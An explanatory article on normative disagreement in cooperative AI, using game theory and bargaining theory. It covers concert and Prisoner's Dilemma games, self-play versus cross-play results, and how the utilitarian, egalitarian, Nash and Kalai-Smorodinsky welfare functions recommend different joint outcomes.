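# Normative disagreement over welfare functions among independently trained AI agents

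## Cooperation between agents that were trained apart

Among artificial agents, normative disagreement occurs when developers have trained their agents on different standards of a good joint outcome, and those standards make incompatible recommendations. The agents may then fail to cooperate even if each is cooperative by its own standard. The subject belongs to cooperative AI, the field that studies how artificial agents can reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved. Most of its concepts come from game theory and bargaining theory.

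In a typical case, two companies each want software to negotiate on their behalf. Each trains an agent offline, on its own machines, and releases it without consulting the other. The two agents later meet. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) starts from this case and calls the companies principals. A principal is the person or organisation that trains an agent and on whose behalf it acts.

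By the time the agents meet, their principals have already made their choices. In an earlier draft by some of the same researchers, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare this situation to a house sale from Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. The buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this and has made no commitment, the buyer gets the low price. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale. A trained agent resembles that buyer because training fixes some trade-off between its principal's interests and everyone else's before the talks begin.

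### Three small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a small table. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell holds a payoff profile, which lists what each player receives, with player 1's payoff first. Here is a pure coordination game.

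| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's complete plan. In a one-round game, it is an action or a lottery over actions. In a longer game, it is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a policy. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

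*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004) finds the equilibria of several games of this size by checking each cell, and the same method works here. If both players choose A, either player would reduce its own payoff from 1 to 0 by switching to B alone, so this is an equilibrium. If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, player 1 would gain by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. Two of the cells are equilibria, the one where both players choose A and the one where both choose B.

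Both outcomes are also efficient. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no player can gain unless another loses, and here no player can get more than 1. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of two people who want to meet at one of several stadium gates and do not care which. Their only problem is choosing the same gate, and a conspicuous one would be enough to solve it.

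In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibrium and efficiency come apart.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Osborne's commercial version has two firms that sell the same good at a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns $1,000. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,200 and its rival loses $200. If both charge the low price, each earns $600. Each firm therefore earns more at the low price, whatever the other does. Defecting is likewise the better choice for each player in the table, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only inefficient cell, since both players would prefer (2, 2). The game is hard because each player is tempted to defect. Nobody disputes what cooperation would consist of, so an engineer building a cooperative agent for this game knows what to aim at.

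Repeating the game changes the incentives. A player who expects to meet the same partner repeatedly can cooperate until the partner defects, then defect in every later round. A partner who defects against this strategy gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, but at most 1 instead of 2 in each round after it. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice for anyone who values each round at least half as much as the one before.

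The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, generalises the point. Sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any average payoff profile that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not determine which of many outcomes the players will settle on.

That second problem arises even in a single round of Bach or Stravinsky, which older texts call the battle of the sexes. Two people are choosing a concert. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather attend either concert together than go alone.

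| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In Osborne's business example, two merging firms use different computer technologies. Both gain from using the same one, and each prefers its own. Settling on either technology is an efficient equilibrium, but the firms rank the two outcomes differently. Stastny and colleagues call a game with this property a bargaining problem. If each firm insists on its own technology, both get nothing, but neither has defected in the sense of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither profits from the mismatch.

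The version shown here is symmetric, meaning that if a payoff profile such as (3, 2) is attainable, so is the swapped profile (2, 3). Symmetry helps a good deal if the players can observe the same random event. Without one, the game still has an equilibrium with equal expected payoffs, in which each player independently picks its favourite concert with probability 3/5. But the players then meet only 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both went to the other's favourite. If they instead watch the same fair coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

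No one has a reason to depart from this plan. Aumann (1987) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that a player who sees the coin's result knows that the other player has seen the same result, and would do worse by choosing a different action from the one planned. A shared coin can only choose among outcomes that are already stable, so it does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A coin could decide which player cooperates while the other defects, but the player chosen to cooperate would still do better by defecting.

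People do use such signals when they get them. In *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016), 214 students in Hong Kong played 60 rounds of a symmetric battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 9 and 3. Among students who met a randomly chosen partner each round, pairs coordinated 54.8% of the time with no announcement. They coordinated 91.1% of the time when a computer first announced one of the two actions to both players, with equal chances. When it announced one of two meaningless symbols instead, they coordinated 58.0% of the time, not significantly more than with no announcement. In theory the symbols work just as well, but the players first have to read them the same way, which matters for agents from separate developers.

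Students who kept the same partner throughout reached 86.9% without a signal, often by taking turns, which earns the same on average as following the coin. Two companies that have never consulted each other have not agreed on a coin or on what heads means, and their agents may not meet often enough to establish turn-taking.

### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers usually train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agents play many rounds and adjust their policies towards what earned more reward. Self-play is play between policies that trained together, and cross-play is play between policies from separate training runs. To measure both, researchers train several pairs of agents in separate runs, match player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, and record the scores in a grid. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of the other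 cells is the cross-play score.

The two averages can be very far apart, even when all agents share a single reward and so have no conflict of interest. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show why in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using a game with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without seeing the other's choice, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine, and a pair from another run probably settles on a different one. If two players who did not train together each pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. They could both find the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out, but self-play trains every pair to avoid it because the other levers are worth more.

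Hu and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints. Twelve agents trained by one leading method, differing only in random seed and in details of their neural networks, averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 with one another. The agents had developed private codes. For example, one agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took that hint as a signal to play the second card.

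Self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025, *Expected Return Symmetries*). A high self-play score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will cooperate with agents it didn't train with.

One partial remedy is Other-Play, a method from Hu and colleagues that randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game during training, such as the card colours in Hanabi, so that an agent cannot rely on a code that depends on those labels. It raised the cross-play score of the same kind of agent from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play almost unchanged. The method requires developers to agree beforehand on how to train, though not on anything else.

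Clashing conventions are only one possible cause of a low cross-play score. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) examines Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. In another, where there was little room for different ways of working, the scores were 259 and 257. The researchers then retrained the agents, starting practice sessions from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Each agent still practised only with its own partner, so no convention could spread between runs. Cross-play in the first kitchen rose from 59 to 140. Much of the original failure therefore came from agents that played badly in unfamiliar situations, an ordinary training defect that has little to do with disagreement.

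Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether separate runs of one laboratory's program can stand in for separate companies. They built many versions of Other-Play that differed in details that independent programmers would choose differently, such as the number of network layers, and kept the eleven that played competently. Agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference.

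The study covers one game and one training method. More importantly for this section, every version had the same objective. Changing the random seed may be a reasonable substitute for having a second team of programmers train the agent, but it doesn't show how agents would cooperate if companies with different aims trained them.

That requires mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict. By 2021, researchers had worked intensively on cooperation between learning agents in such games, but most of the games resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues observe in their draft that these games have "a single salient notion" of cooperation, so developers can choose compatible policies relatively easily without talking to each other. They mention a 2018 study of negotiation between learning agents as an exception, since it allowed for several incompatible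 agreements, but it did not pair agents from separate training runs. Researchers had therefore given little attention to the situation the two companies face, in which there are several cooperative outcomes and the agents are not trained together.

The symmetric concert game is a mild case of this problem. Flipping a fair coin yields the highest possible total and gives both players the same expected payoff, so two principals working separately could well choose it. Most real negotiations are not symmetric. When one agreement is worth much more to one side than any agreement is worth to the other, the outcome that treats both sides equally can differ from the one with the largest total. The welfare functions (rules for scoring outcomes on behalf of the group) on which principals might train their agents can then rank different outcomes highest.

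## Welfare functions and the outcomes they choose

Changing three numbers in the concert game is enough to create such a conflict. In the asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues study, player 1 values the Bach concert highly and player 2 values it little.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player still prefers its own composer, and meeting at either concert is still an efficient equilibrium. However, this bargaining problem is asymmetric because the players can attain payoffs of (4, 1) but not (1, 4).

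The players can also divide their evenings between the two concerts by alternating over many rounds or by following a shared random signal. If they go to Bach a fraction p of the time and to Stravinsky otherwise, their average payoffs are (2 + 2p, 2 − p). As p rises, player 1 gains twice as much as player 2 loses. Every value of p from 0 to 1 is efficient, so efficiency alone does not determine which one to choose.

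A welfare function recommends the attainable outcome with the highest score. Most welfare functions also depend on the disagreement point, which is what the players receive if they reach no agreement. Here it is (0, 0), the result of going to different concerts. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the four best-known functions. In the formulas below, x₁ and x₂ are the players' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. Their aspirations, a₁ and a₂, are the most each player could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would.

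| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | x₁ + x₂ |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂ |
| Nash | (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) |

The economist John Harsanyi gave the utilitarian function its standard modern defence in a 1955 paper. The function is the players' total payoff, which in the concert game is 4 + p and is highest when they always go to Bach. The egalitarian function, from a 1977 paper by Ehud Kalai, is the smaller of the two players' gains over disagreement. In this game that is player 2's gain, 2 − p, which is highest when the players always go to Stravinsky.

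Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed maximizing the product of the two players' gains. Here that product is 4 + 2p − 2p². It equals 4 at either concert and peaks at 4.5 when p is one half, giving average payoffs of (3, 1.5). Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each player should get the same fraction of its aspiration. The aspirations in this game are 4 and 2, and an even split between the concerts gives each player three quarters of its own, which is again (3, 1.5).

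The disagreement point can change these results. Suppose player 2 could spend the evening elsewhere for a payoff of 1.5. The Nash function would then select Stravinsky every time, because player 2 now gains so little from an agreement that any evening at Bach reduces the product of the players' gains. The utilitarian formula does not include the disagreement point, so it would still select (4, 1), which player 2 would refuse. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the choice to outcomes neither player would refuse solves this problem.

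### Comparing one player's payoffs with the other's

Suppose the developer of player 2 multiplies all of that player's payoffs by three. The two meetings are now worth (4, 3) and (2, 6). Player 2 still ranks the concerts in the same order and would accept the same gambles between them, but two of the four functions change their recommendations.

| Function | Time at Bach, original game | Payoffs | Time at Bach, after tripling | Payoffs |
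|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 4, 1 | 0% | 2, 6 |
| Egalitarian | 0% | 2, 2 | 80% | 3.6, 3.6 |
| Nash | 50% | 3, 1.5 | 50% | 3, 4.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50% | 3, 1.5 | 50% | 3, 4.5 |

Tripling player 2's payoffs brings the total to 7 at Bach and 8 at Stravinsky, so the utilitarian choice changes to Stravinsky. Player 2 is 4 points ahead there, and equal gains require Bach on four evenings in every five. The Nash choice does not change, because tripling one factor triples every product and the same outcome still has the highest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice does not change either, because player 2's aspiration triples along with its payoffs.

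Anyone who trains an agent on the utilitarian or egalitarian function must therefore assume that the numbers are comparable across players, so that a gain of 3 for player 2 matters as much as a gain of 3 for player 1. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility.

Someone who rejects these comparisons between players' payoffs can still argue for the coin toss. Halving player 1's payoffs in the original game changes the payoffs from the two meetings to (2, 1) and (1, 2). The game is then symmetric, and an even split is the obvious answer. If the halving changed nothing important, an even split is also the answer to the original game. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions coincide here for the same reason, since the game is asymmetric only in its payoff units.

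Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses an everyday example to defend comparing different people's utilities. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, who wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, has to compare the friends' enjoyment. Harsanyi argues that people's utilities differ for reasons such as genes, education and experience, which work through psychological laws common to everyone. Estimates of another person's utility may often be wrong without being meaningless. Harsanyi admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others really enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art.

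Harsanyi also distinguishes comparisons of utility differences, meaning how much each person gains or loses, from comparisons of utility levels, meaning how well off each person is. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, while the philosopher John Rawls's rule of favouring whoever is worst off requires comparing levels. Kalai's egalitarian function resembles Rawls's rule but compares differences, because it uses each player's gain over the disagreement outcome. If player 1 in the tripled game had 10 extra points whatever happened, Kalai's function would still select Bach 80% of the time. Rawls's rule would select Stravinsky every time, since player 2 would always be worse off.

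The problem is harder with trained agents because a developer can triple every reward in training without changing which policy earns the most. As a result, no one can tell from the rewards alone how much an outcome matters to the principal.

Money can help because it gives both sides a common unit and a way to compensate each other. Nash notes that when money measures both sides' gains and they can pay each other, his solution gives them equal profits. If the concert payoffs were sums of money, the players could always go to Bach, and player 1 could hand over 1.5 each time, leaving both with 2.5. That arrangement scores highest on all four functions. The functions therefore conflict partly because the principals can't or won't arrange such payments.

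### Impartiality and unreasonable demands

The four functions share two properties that Stastny and colleagues describe as relatively uncontroversial. Each recommends an efficient outcome, and each is impartial, meaning that its score does not change when the players' names are swapped. In some games, these properties are enough to determine the outcome.

Suppose an impartial function gives its highest score in a symmetric game to the outcome (a, b). The swapped outcome (b, a) is also attainable and has the same score. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives each player an expected payoff of (a + b)/2. If the function never scores an even mixture of two equally good outcomes below the outcomes themselves, the coin toss also gets the highest score. Efficiency then requires this equal payoff to be the largest the players can reach, so the same plan is optimal under every such function.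 In the symmetric concert game from the previous section, that plan is the coin toss that gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5.

Stastny and colleagues make this claim for all impartial functions, which is slightly too strong. A function that adds the squares of the payoffs is impartial, yet it gives (3, 2) a score of 13 and the coin 12.5. The utilitarian function is indifferent, since every division of time between the two concerts has a total payoff of 5. The coin is still optimal under all four functions, so principals who choose among these four can easily agree on it.

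Impartiality can also show that a demand is unreasonable in an asymmetric game. Stastny and colleagues describe a concert game in which one meeting is worth (15, 10) and the other (1, 11). Both are efficient, because player 2 gets one point more from (1, 11). But swapping the payoffs in (15, 10) gives (10, 15), which is better than (1, 11) for both players. An impartial function gives (10, 15) the same score as (15, 10), even though (10, 15) is unattainable, and any function that rewards a gain for both players scores it above (1, 11). No function with both properties can therefore choose (1, 11) over (15, 10).

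This test is known as Suppes-Sen dominance, after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* treats it as a minimal standard of justice for bargaining that utilitarians and egalitarians can both accept. A principal whose agent holds out for (1, 11) cannot defend that demand by any standard that satisfies the test. However, (1, 11) can still be useful as part of a compromise. If the players can mix the two meetings, choosing (1, 11) a third of the time maximizes the egalitarian function and gives both players an average of 10.33. Compared with always choosing the other meeting, player 1 loses about 4.67 points and player 2 gains a third of a point.

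In the main concert game, the test rules out no outcome between (4, 1) and (2, 2), so both principals could pass it and still disagree. The result also depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. After the tripling, going to Bach 60% of the time gives (3.2, 4.2). Swapping the two players' payoffs gives (4.2, 3.2), which is better for both players than the (4, 3) they get from always going to Bach. Always going to Bach, which was the utilitarian recommendation before the tripling, therefore fails the test.

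Mariotti proves that the Nash function is the only one unaffected by rescaling whose choice always passes the test, so it is the only option for a developer who distrusts the units but wants to pass under any scaling. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function can fail. In one of Mariotti's examples, it selects about (0.78, 0.69) although (0.725, 0.8) is attainable, and swapping the payoffs in the second profile gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both players. The function is impartial when the players exchange everything, including their aspirations, but exchanging only their payoffs can change its score because it divides each gain by that player's own aspiration.

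### Axioms that separate the functions

Bargaining theorists compare welfare functions by the axioms they satisfy, which are general properties that a choice should have. Two are efficiency and impartiality. A third is invariance to rescaling, which the tripled game illustrated. The other two concern what should happen when the set of possible agreements changes.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a choice to stay the same when unchosen options are added or removed. Suppose the players learn of a third concert, worth nothing to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash recommendations do not change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky recommendation moves from (3, 1.5) to about (2.67, 1.67), although it involves no visits to the new concert. Player 2 receives more because player 2's best possible payoff has risen from 2 to 2.5.

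Nash defended the axiom by imagining two rational people who would agree on a certain bargain if many were possible. He argued that they should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance, and that doing so should not change which bargain they choose. The argument is persuasive about consistent choice but less so about fairness, because someone who gave up a good opportunity for the sake of an agreement might reasonably expect some credit for it. Mariotti defends Nash's solution as fair but agrees with critics that this axiom is hard to see as a requirement of fair arbitration.

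Resource monotonicity requires that no player lose when the available agreements improve. Suppose player 2's payoff from Stravinsky rises from 2 to 4, while everything else in the original game stays the same. Under the egalitarian function, both players' payoffs rise from 2 to 2.8. Player 1's payoff falls under each of the other functions, from 4 to 2 under the utilitarian function, from 3 to 2.33 under the Nash function and from 3 to 2.8 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky function.

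Stastny and colleagues say that the Kalai-Smorodinsky function satisfies resource monotonicity, but Kıbrıs explains that it satisfies only a weaker version, in which a player must not lose from an improvement that leaves the other player's aspiration unchanged. The Nash function does not satisfy even this version. If Bach becomes worth 1.2 to player 2 instead of 1, neither aspiration changes, but the Nash function raises the time at Bach from one half to three quarters, and player 2's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function gives both players more than before the change, about (3.11, 1.56).

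| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes, if ties go to efficient outcomes | yes | yes |
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance to rescaling | no | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Resource monotonicity | no | yes, where no ties arise | no | weaker version only |

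Nash proved that when players can use lotteries, the Nash function is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms. It fails the fifth, monotonicity, so any function that satisfies monotonicity must violate one of the other four. The proof extends the halving argument. It rescales the players' payoffs until the Nash choice is (1, 1), then encloses the attainable payoffs in a larger symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. Efficiency and impartiality require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires the same choice from the smaller set, and invariance extends the result to the original units.

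### The case for each function

*On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) distinguishes three forms of Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism. One is based on what people would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Someone equally likely to be player 1 or player 2 expects 2.5 from Bach, 2.25 from an even split and 2 from Stravinsky. They would choose Bach, and would always choose the outcome with the highest total.

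Another defence is a theorem about group decisions under uncertainty. It assumes that individuals and the group all follow the ordinary rules of expected utility. It also assumes, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, that the group's ranking respects any preference everyone shares between uncertain prospects. Under these assumptions, the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, and *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* acknowledges that equal weights need a further assumption. The theorem therefore does not settle the dispute about units, because a weight of one third on player 2's payoffs would exactly cancel the tripling.

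This reasoning is also the basis of an objection to the Nash function. In the concert game, the Nash function gives Bach and Stravinsky the same score of 4 but gives a coin toss between them 4.5, even though the toss can only result in one or the other. Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, argues that randomising a rational choice should make it neither better nor worse, and finds that both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions violate this principle. Peitler favours relative utilitarianism, which puts each player's payoffs on a common scale before adding them. With each player's disagreement payoff set at 0 and best payoff at 1, Bach becomes (1, 0.5) and Stravinsky (0.5, 1). Every division of time between the two concerts then has the same total of 1.5, so this function cannot be used to choose among them.

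Nash accepted that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains. The disagreement is about whether players value an equal chance of a good outcome in itself. If they do, a coin toss can be better than either of its results.

Egalitarians can appeal to Rawls's concern for the worst-off, and also to monotonicity, which means that any improvement in the available agreements benefits both sides, so neither has a reason to obstruct one. Kalai showed that only the egalitarian function combines monotonicity with impartiality, a weak form of efficiency and independence from where each player's scale begins. However, the egalitarian function can justify a large loss for one player by a tiny gain for the player who is behind, as in the game with (15, 10) and (1, 11).

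The Nash function is a compromise between a larger total and more equal gains. In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. This transfer changes their gains from 14 and 4 to 12 and 5, so the total falls from 18 to 17 while the product rises from 56 to 60.

Maximising the product of payoffs is harder to justify. *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2018) suggests one reason. Suppose a mediator can only estimate the chance that each side will accept a given proposal. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both accept is their product, so a mediator who wants a deal should maximise it. This supports multiplying payoffs only to the extent that a side's payoff tracks its willingness to accept.

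The Nash solution also has support from models in which the players pursue only their own interests. Kıbrıs reports a 1986 result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that when two players take turns making offers and lose something by delay, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. In these models, the Nash function predicts where hard bargaining will end, but this does not show that the result is fair.

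The predicted result gives less to the side that is more afraid of ending up with nothing, which is plainly awkward as a standard of fairness. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union bargaining with a candidate country over a tariff rate between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash function gives a tariff of one half. If the candidate becomes more cautious, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to one third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function also lowers the tariff, but only to 0.38.

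Invariance to rescaling covers only changes of unit and starting point. Other changes that preserve a player's ranking of outcomes can still alter the Nash solution, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*. A function for two players cannot avoid this problem by using the rankings alone. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that any such function must either let one player dictate the outcome or always end in disagreement.

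The Kalai-Smorodinsky function appeals to those who think a fair share should depend on what each side could realistically have hoped for. Under it, both players give up the same proportion of their best possible gain, which doesn't require comparing one player's gain with the other's. Its weakness is that an option nobody intends to use can raise a player's best possible gain, and therefore that player's share.

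## What counts as normative disagreement, and why it might arise

Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have separately trained agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Whether two agents disagree in this sense depends on the game as well as their training. A utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent do not disagree in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is optimal under both functions. They do disagree in the asymmetric concert game, where Bach every evening is optimal under one function and Stravinsky every evening is optimal under the other.

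The researchers add that disagreement comes in degrees, and as an example they compare the highest utilitarian score in a game with the highest egalitarian score. This is a poor measure of disagreement. The scores differ by 3 in the asymmetric game (5 and 2) and by 2.5 in the symmetric game (5 and 2.5), although in the symmetric game a fair coin toss is optimal under both functions. A more informative measure is how much the players lose when each follows its own function.

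An earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues has a stricter definition, which describes a game instead of a pair of agents. It starts with a set of welfare functions and keeps those that some equilibrium of the game maximises. The game is a mixed-motive coordination problem if two of the remaining functions, w and v, meet a further condition. The result must be inefficient whenever player 1 uses its policy from a pair that maximises w and player 2 uses its policy from a pair that maximises v.

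The symmetric concert game does not meet this definition for the four functions in the previous section, since a single plan, the shared coin toss, maximises all of them. The asymmetric game meets it because a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent go to different concerts on the first evening, so they lose at least that evening whatever they do afterwards. A game meets the definition whether the agents lose one evening or a thousand.

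### Collisions between agents that do not react

The losses are largest when neither agent adjusts to the other. Suppose each agent follows the plan that is best by its own welfare function in the asymmetric game, whatever its partner does. The utilitarian agent always goes to Bach and the egalitarian agent always goes to Stravinsky. The Nash agent alternates between them, and a Kalai-Smorodinsky agent would do the same. These are the average payoffs for each pairing.

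| | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 Nash | Player 2 egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 utilitarian | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 Nash | 2, 0.5 | 3, 1.5 if in step; 0, 0 if not | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 egalitarian | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent never choose the same concert. Either one, when paired with a Nash agent, meets it every second evening. The utilitarian and Nash agents meet at Bach, for average payoffs of half of (4, 1), while the egalitarian and Nash agents meet at Stravinsky, for half of (2, 2).

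Neither player gains by refusing to give way. Player 1 would get 2 if it gave way completely and always went to Stravinsky with player 2, and player 2 would get 1 if it gave way completely instead. When the agents have different welfare functions and clash, neither ever gets more than it would by giving way completely, and at least one gets less.

This kind of failure does not require selfishness. When player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian, each agent holds the function that favours its own side, so the clash may look like greed. But if they exchange functions, player 1 goes to Stravinsky, where player 2 does best, and player 2 goes to Bach, where player 1 does best, so they still spend every evening apart.

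Agents can also fail to coordinate when they agree on a welfare function. Turn-taking is a common way to share unequal rewards. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) identifies it as the efficient and even-handed outcome in the Battle of the Exes, a related repeated game in which the players have to choose different actions. But the players need to agree on whose turn comes first, and the Nash function does not settle this, because either order gives the same long-run average. If player 1 starts at Bach, player 2 starts at Stravinsky and both switch every evening, they never meet. Both definitions exclude this case, since the two agents have the same welfare function.

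The alternators' problem is much easier to solve, however. After each missed meeting, each agent can toss its own coin to decide whether to switch concerts or repeat the last one. They meet as soon as one switches and the other repeats, which takes two evenings on average, and neither loses anything by changing. A utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent could also meet if one of them changed its plan, but that agent would give up the outcome its welfare function ranks highest.

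### Similar failures with other causes

The out-of-step alternators are a case of pure miscoordination, in which the players have no preference about how they coordinate, as long as they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar failure in an experiment. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had a reason to prefer one side of the road, so any common rule would have solved the problem.

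Defection differs from normative disagreement because the defector profits from it, whereas nobody in the concert game gains from a missed meeting. The two are harder to tell apart in games that combine a temptation to cheat with several fair outcomes. In such a game, an agent that sometimes takes extra for itself may be evening out the totals, as an egalitarian plan requires, but this can look like defection to a utilitarian partner.

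Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should treat normative disagreement differently from defection. Punishment gives a defecting partner a reason to stop, but if the partner is following a plan that is fair by its own standard, punishing it may only add to the losses.

An agent can also appeal to fairness out of self-interest. Player 1's principal gets the most under the utilitarian function and player 2's principal gets the most under the egalitarian one, so each player could adopt the function that favors its principal without believing in it. Swapping their roles would expose this, because a sincere utilitarian would still recommend Bach, while an opportunist would switch to the egalitarian function in player 2's position.

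Even that test has a loophole. Tripling player 2's payoffs changes the utilitarian recommendation from Bach to Stravinsky, so player 2's principal could accept the utilitarian function and argue about the payoff units instead. Under the 2021 definition, disagreement is still normative when principals chose their welfare functions for selfish reasons. The motive doesn't affect the payoffs, but it may affect the remedy, since an opportunist is less likely to accept a neutral procedure for choosing between the functions.

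Agents may also clash because they disagree about facts, which better information would resolve. Suppose both agents are utilitarian, but player 2's developer wrongly believes that Stravinsky is worth 4 to player 2 instead of 2. Player 2's agent calculates a total of 6 for Stravinsky and chooses it, while player 1's agent calculates a total of 5 for Bach and chooses that.

Stastny and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that both agents have a correct model of the game, including each other's rewards. They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp. When the evidence is compatible with several reasonable beliefs, developers may disagree about which one an agent should act on, much as they disagree about welfare functions.

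### Its place among the risks from multiple agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objectives fail to cooperate. Conflict is any inefficient outcome among agents whose objectives only partly overlap. Collusion is cooperation that society does not want, such as price-fixing.

By these definitions, every clash in the concert game is a conflict, even the one where each agent defers to the other. That case fits awkwardly, because the report's account of conflict emphasises selfish incentives. The report cites the 2021 paper under both headings, first on whether conventions from separate groups of agents are compatible and then on how to choose among several equilibria.

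The classification affects which remedies look promising. *Institutional AI* (2026) adopts these categories and argues that shared standards and protocols can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict results directly from agents maximising their own utility. Normative disagreement fits neither description well. A shared standard would end it, just as a common rule would have helped the two driving models, but whichever standard is chosen, at least one developer would do better under another.

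Other researchers define the terms differently. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers why highly capable AI systems might fight even though they would all prefer some peaceful outcome. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.) Clifton's main explanations are private information, an inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination. Miscoordination here includes cases where agents with different preferences have committed to incompatible demands, so it covers normative disagreement.

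### Why independently trained agents might disagree

The concert game shows that normative disagreement is possible. The case for expecting it among real agents has four premises.

1. Many interactions have several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently.
2. Impartial welfare functions recommend different outcomes in the asymmetric ones.
3. Developers will not all train their agents towards the same function.
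4. The agents will not repair the difference after they meet.

All four must hold in the same interaction for the agents to fail. The last two are the most open to doubt, particularly for agents built on language models.

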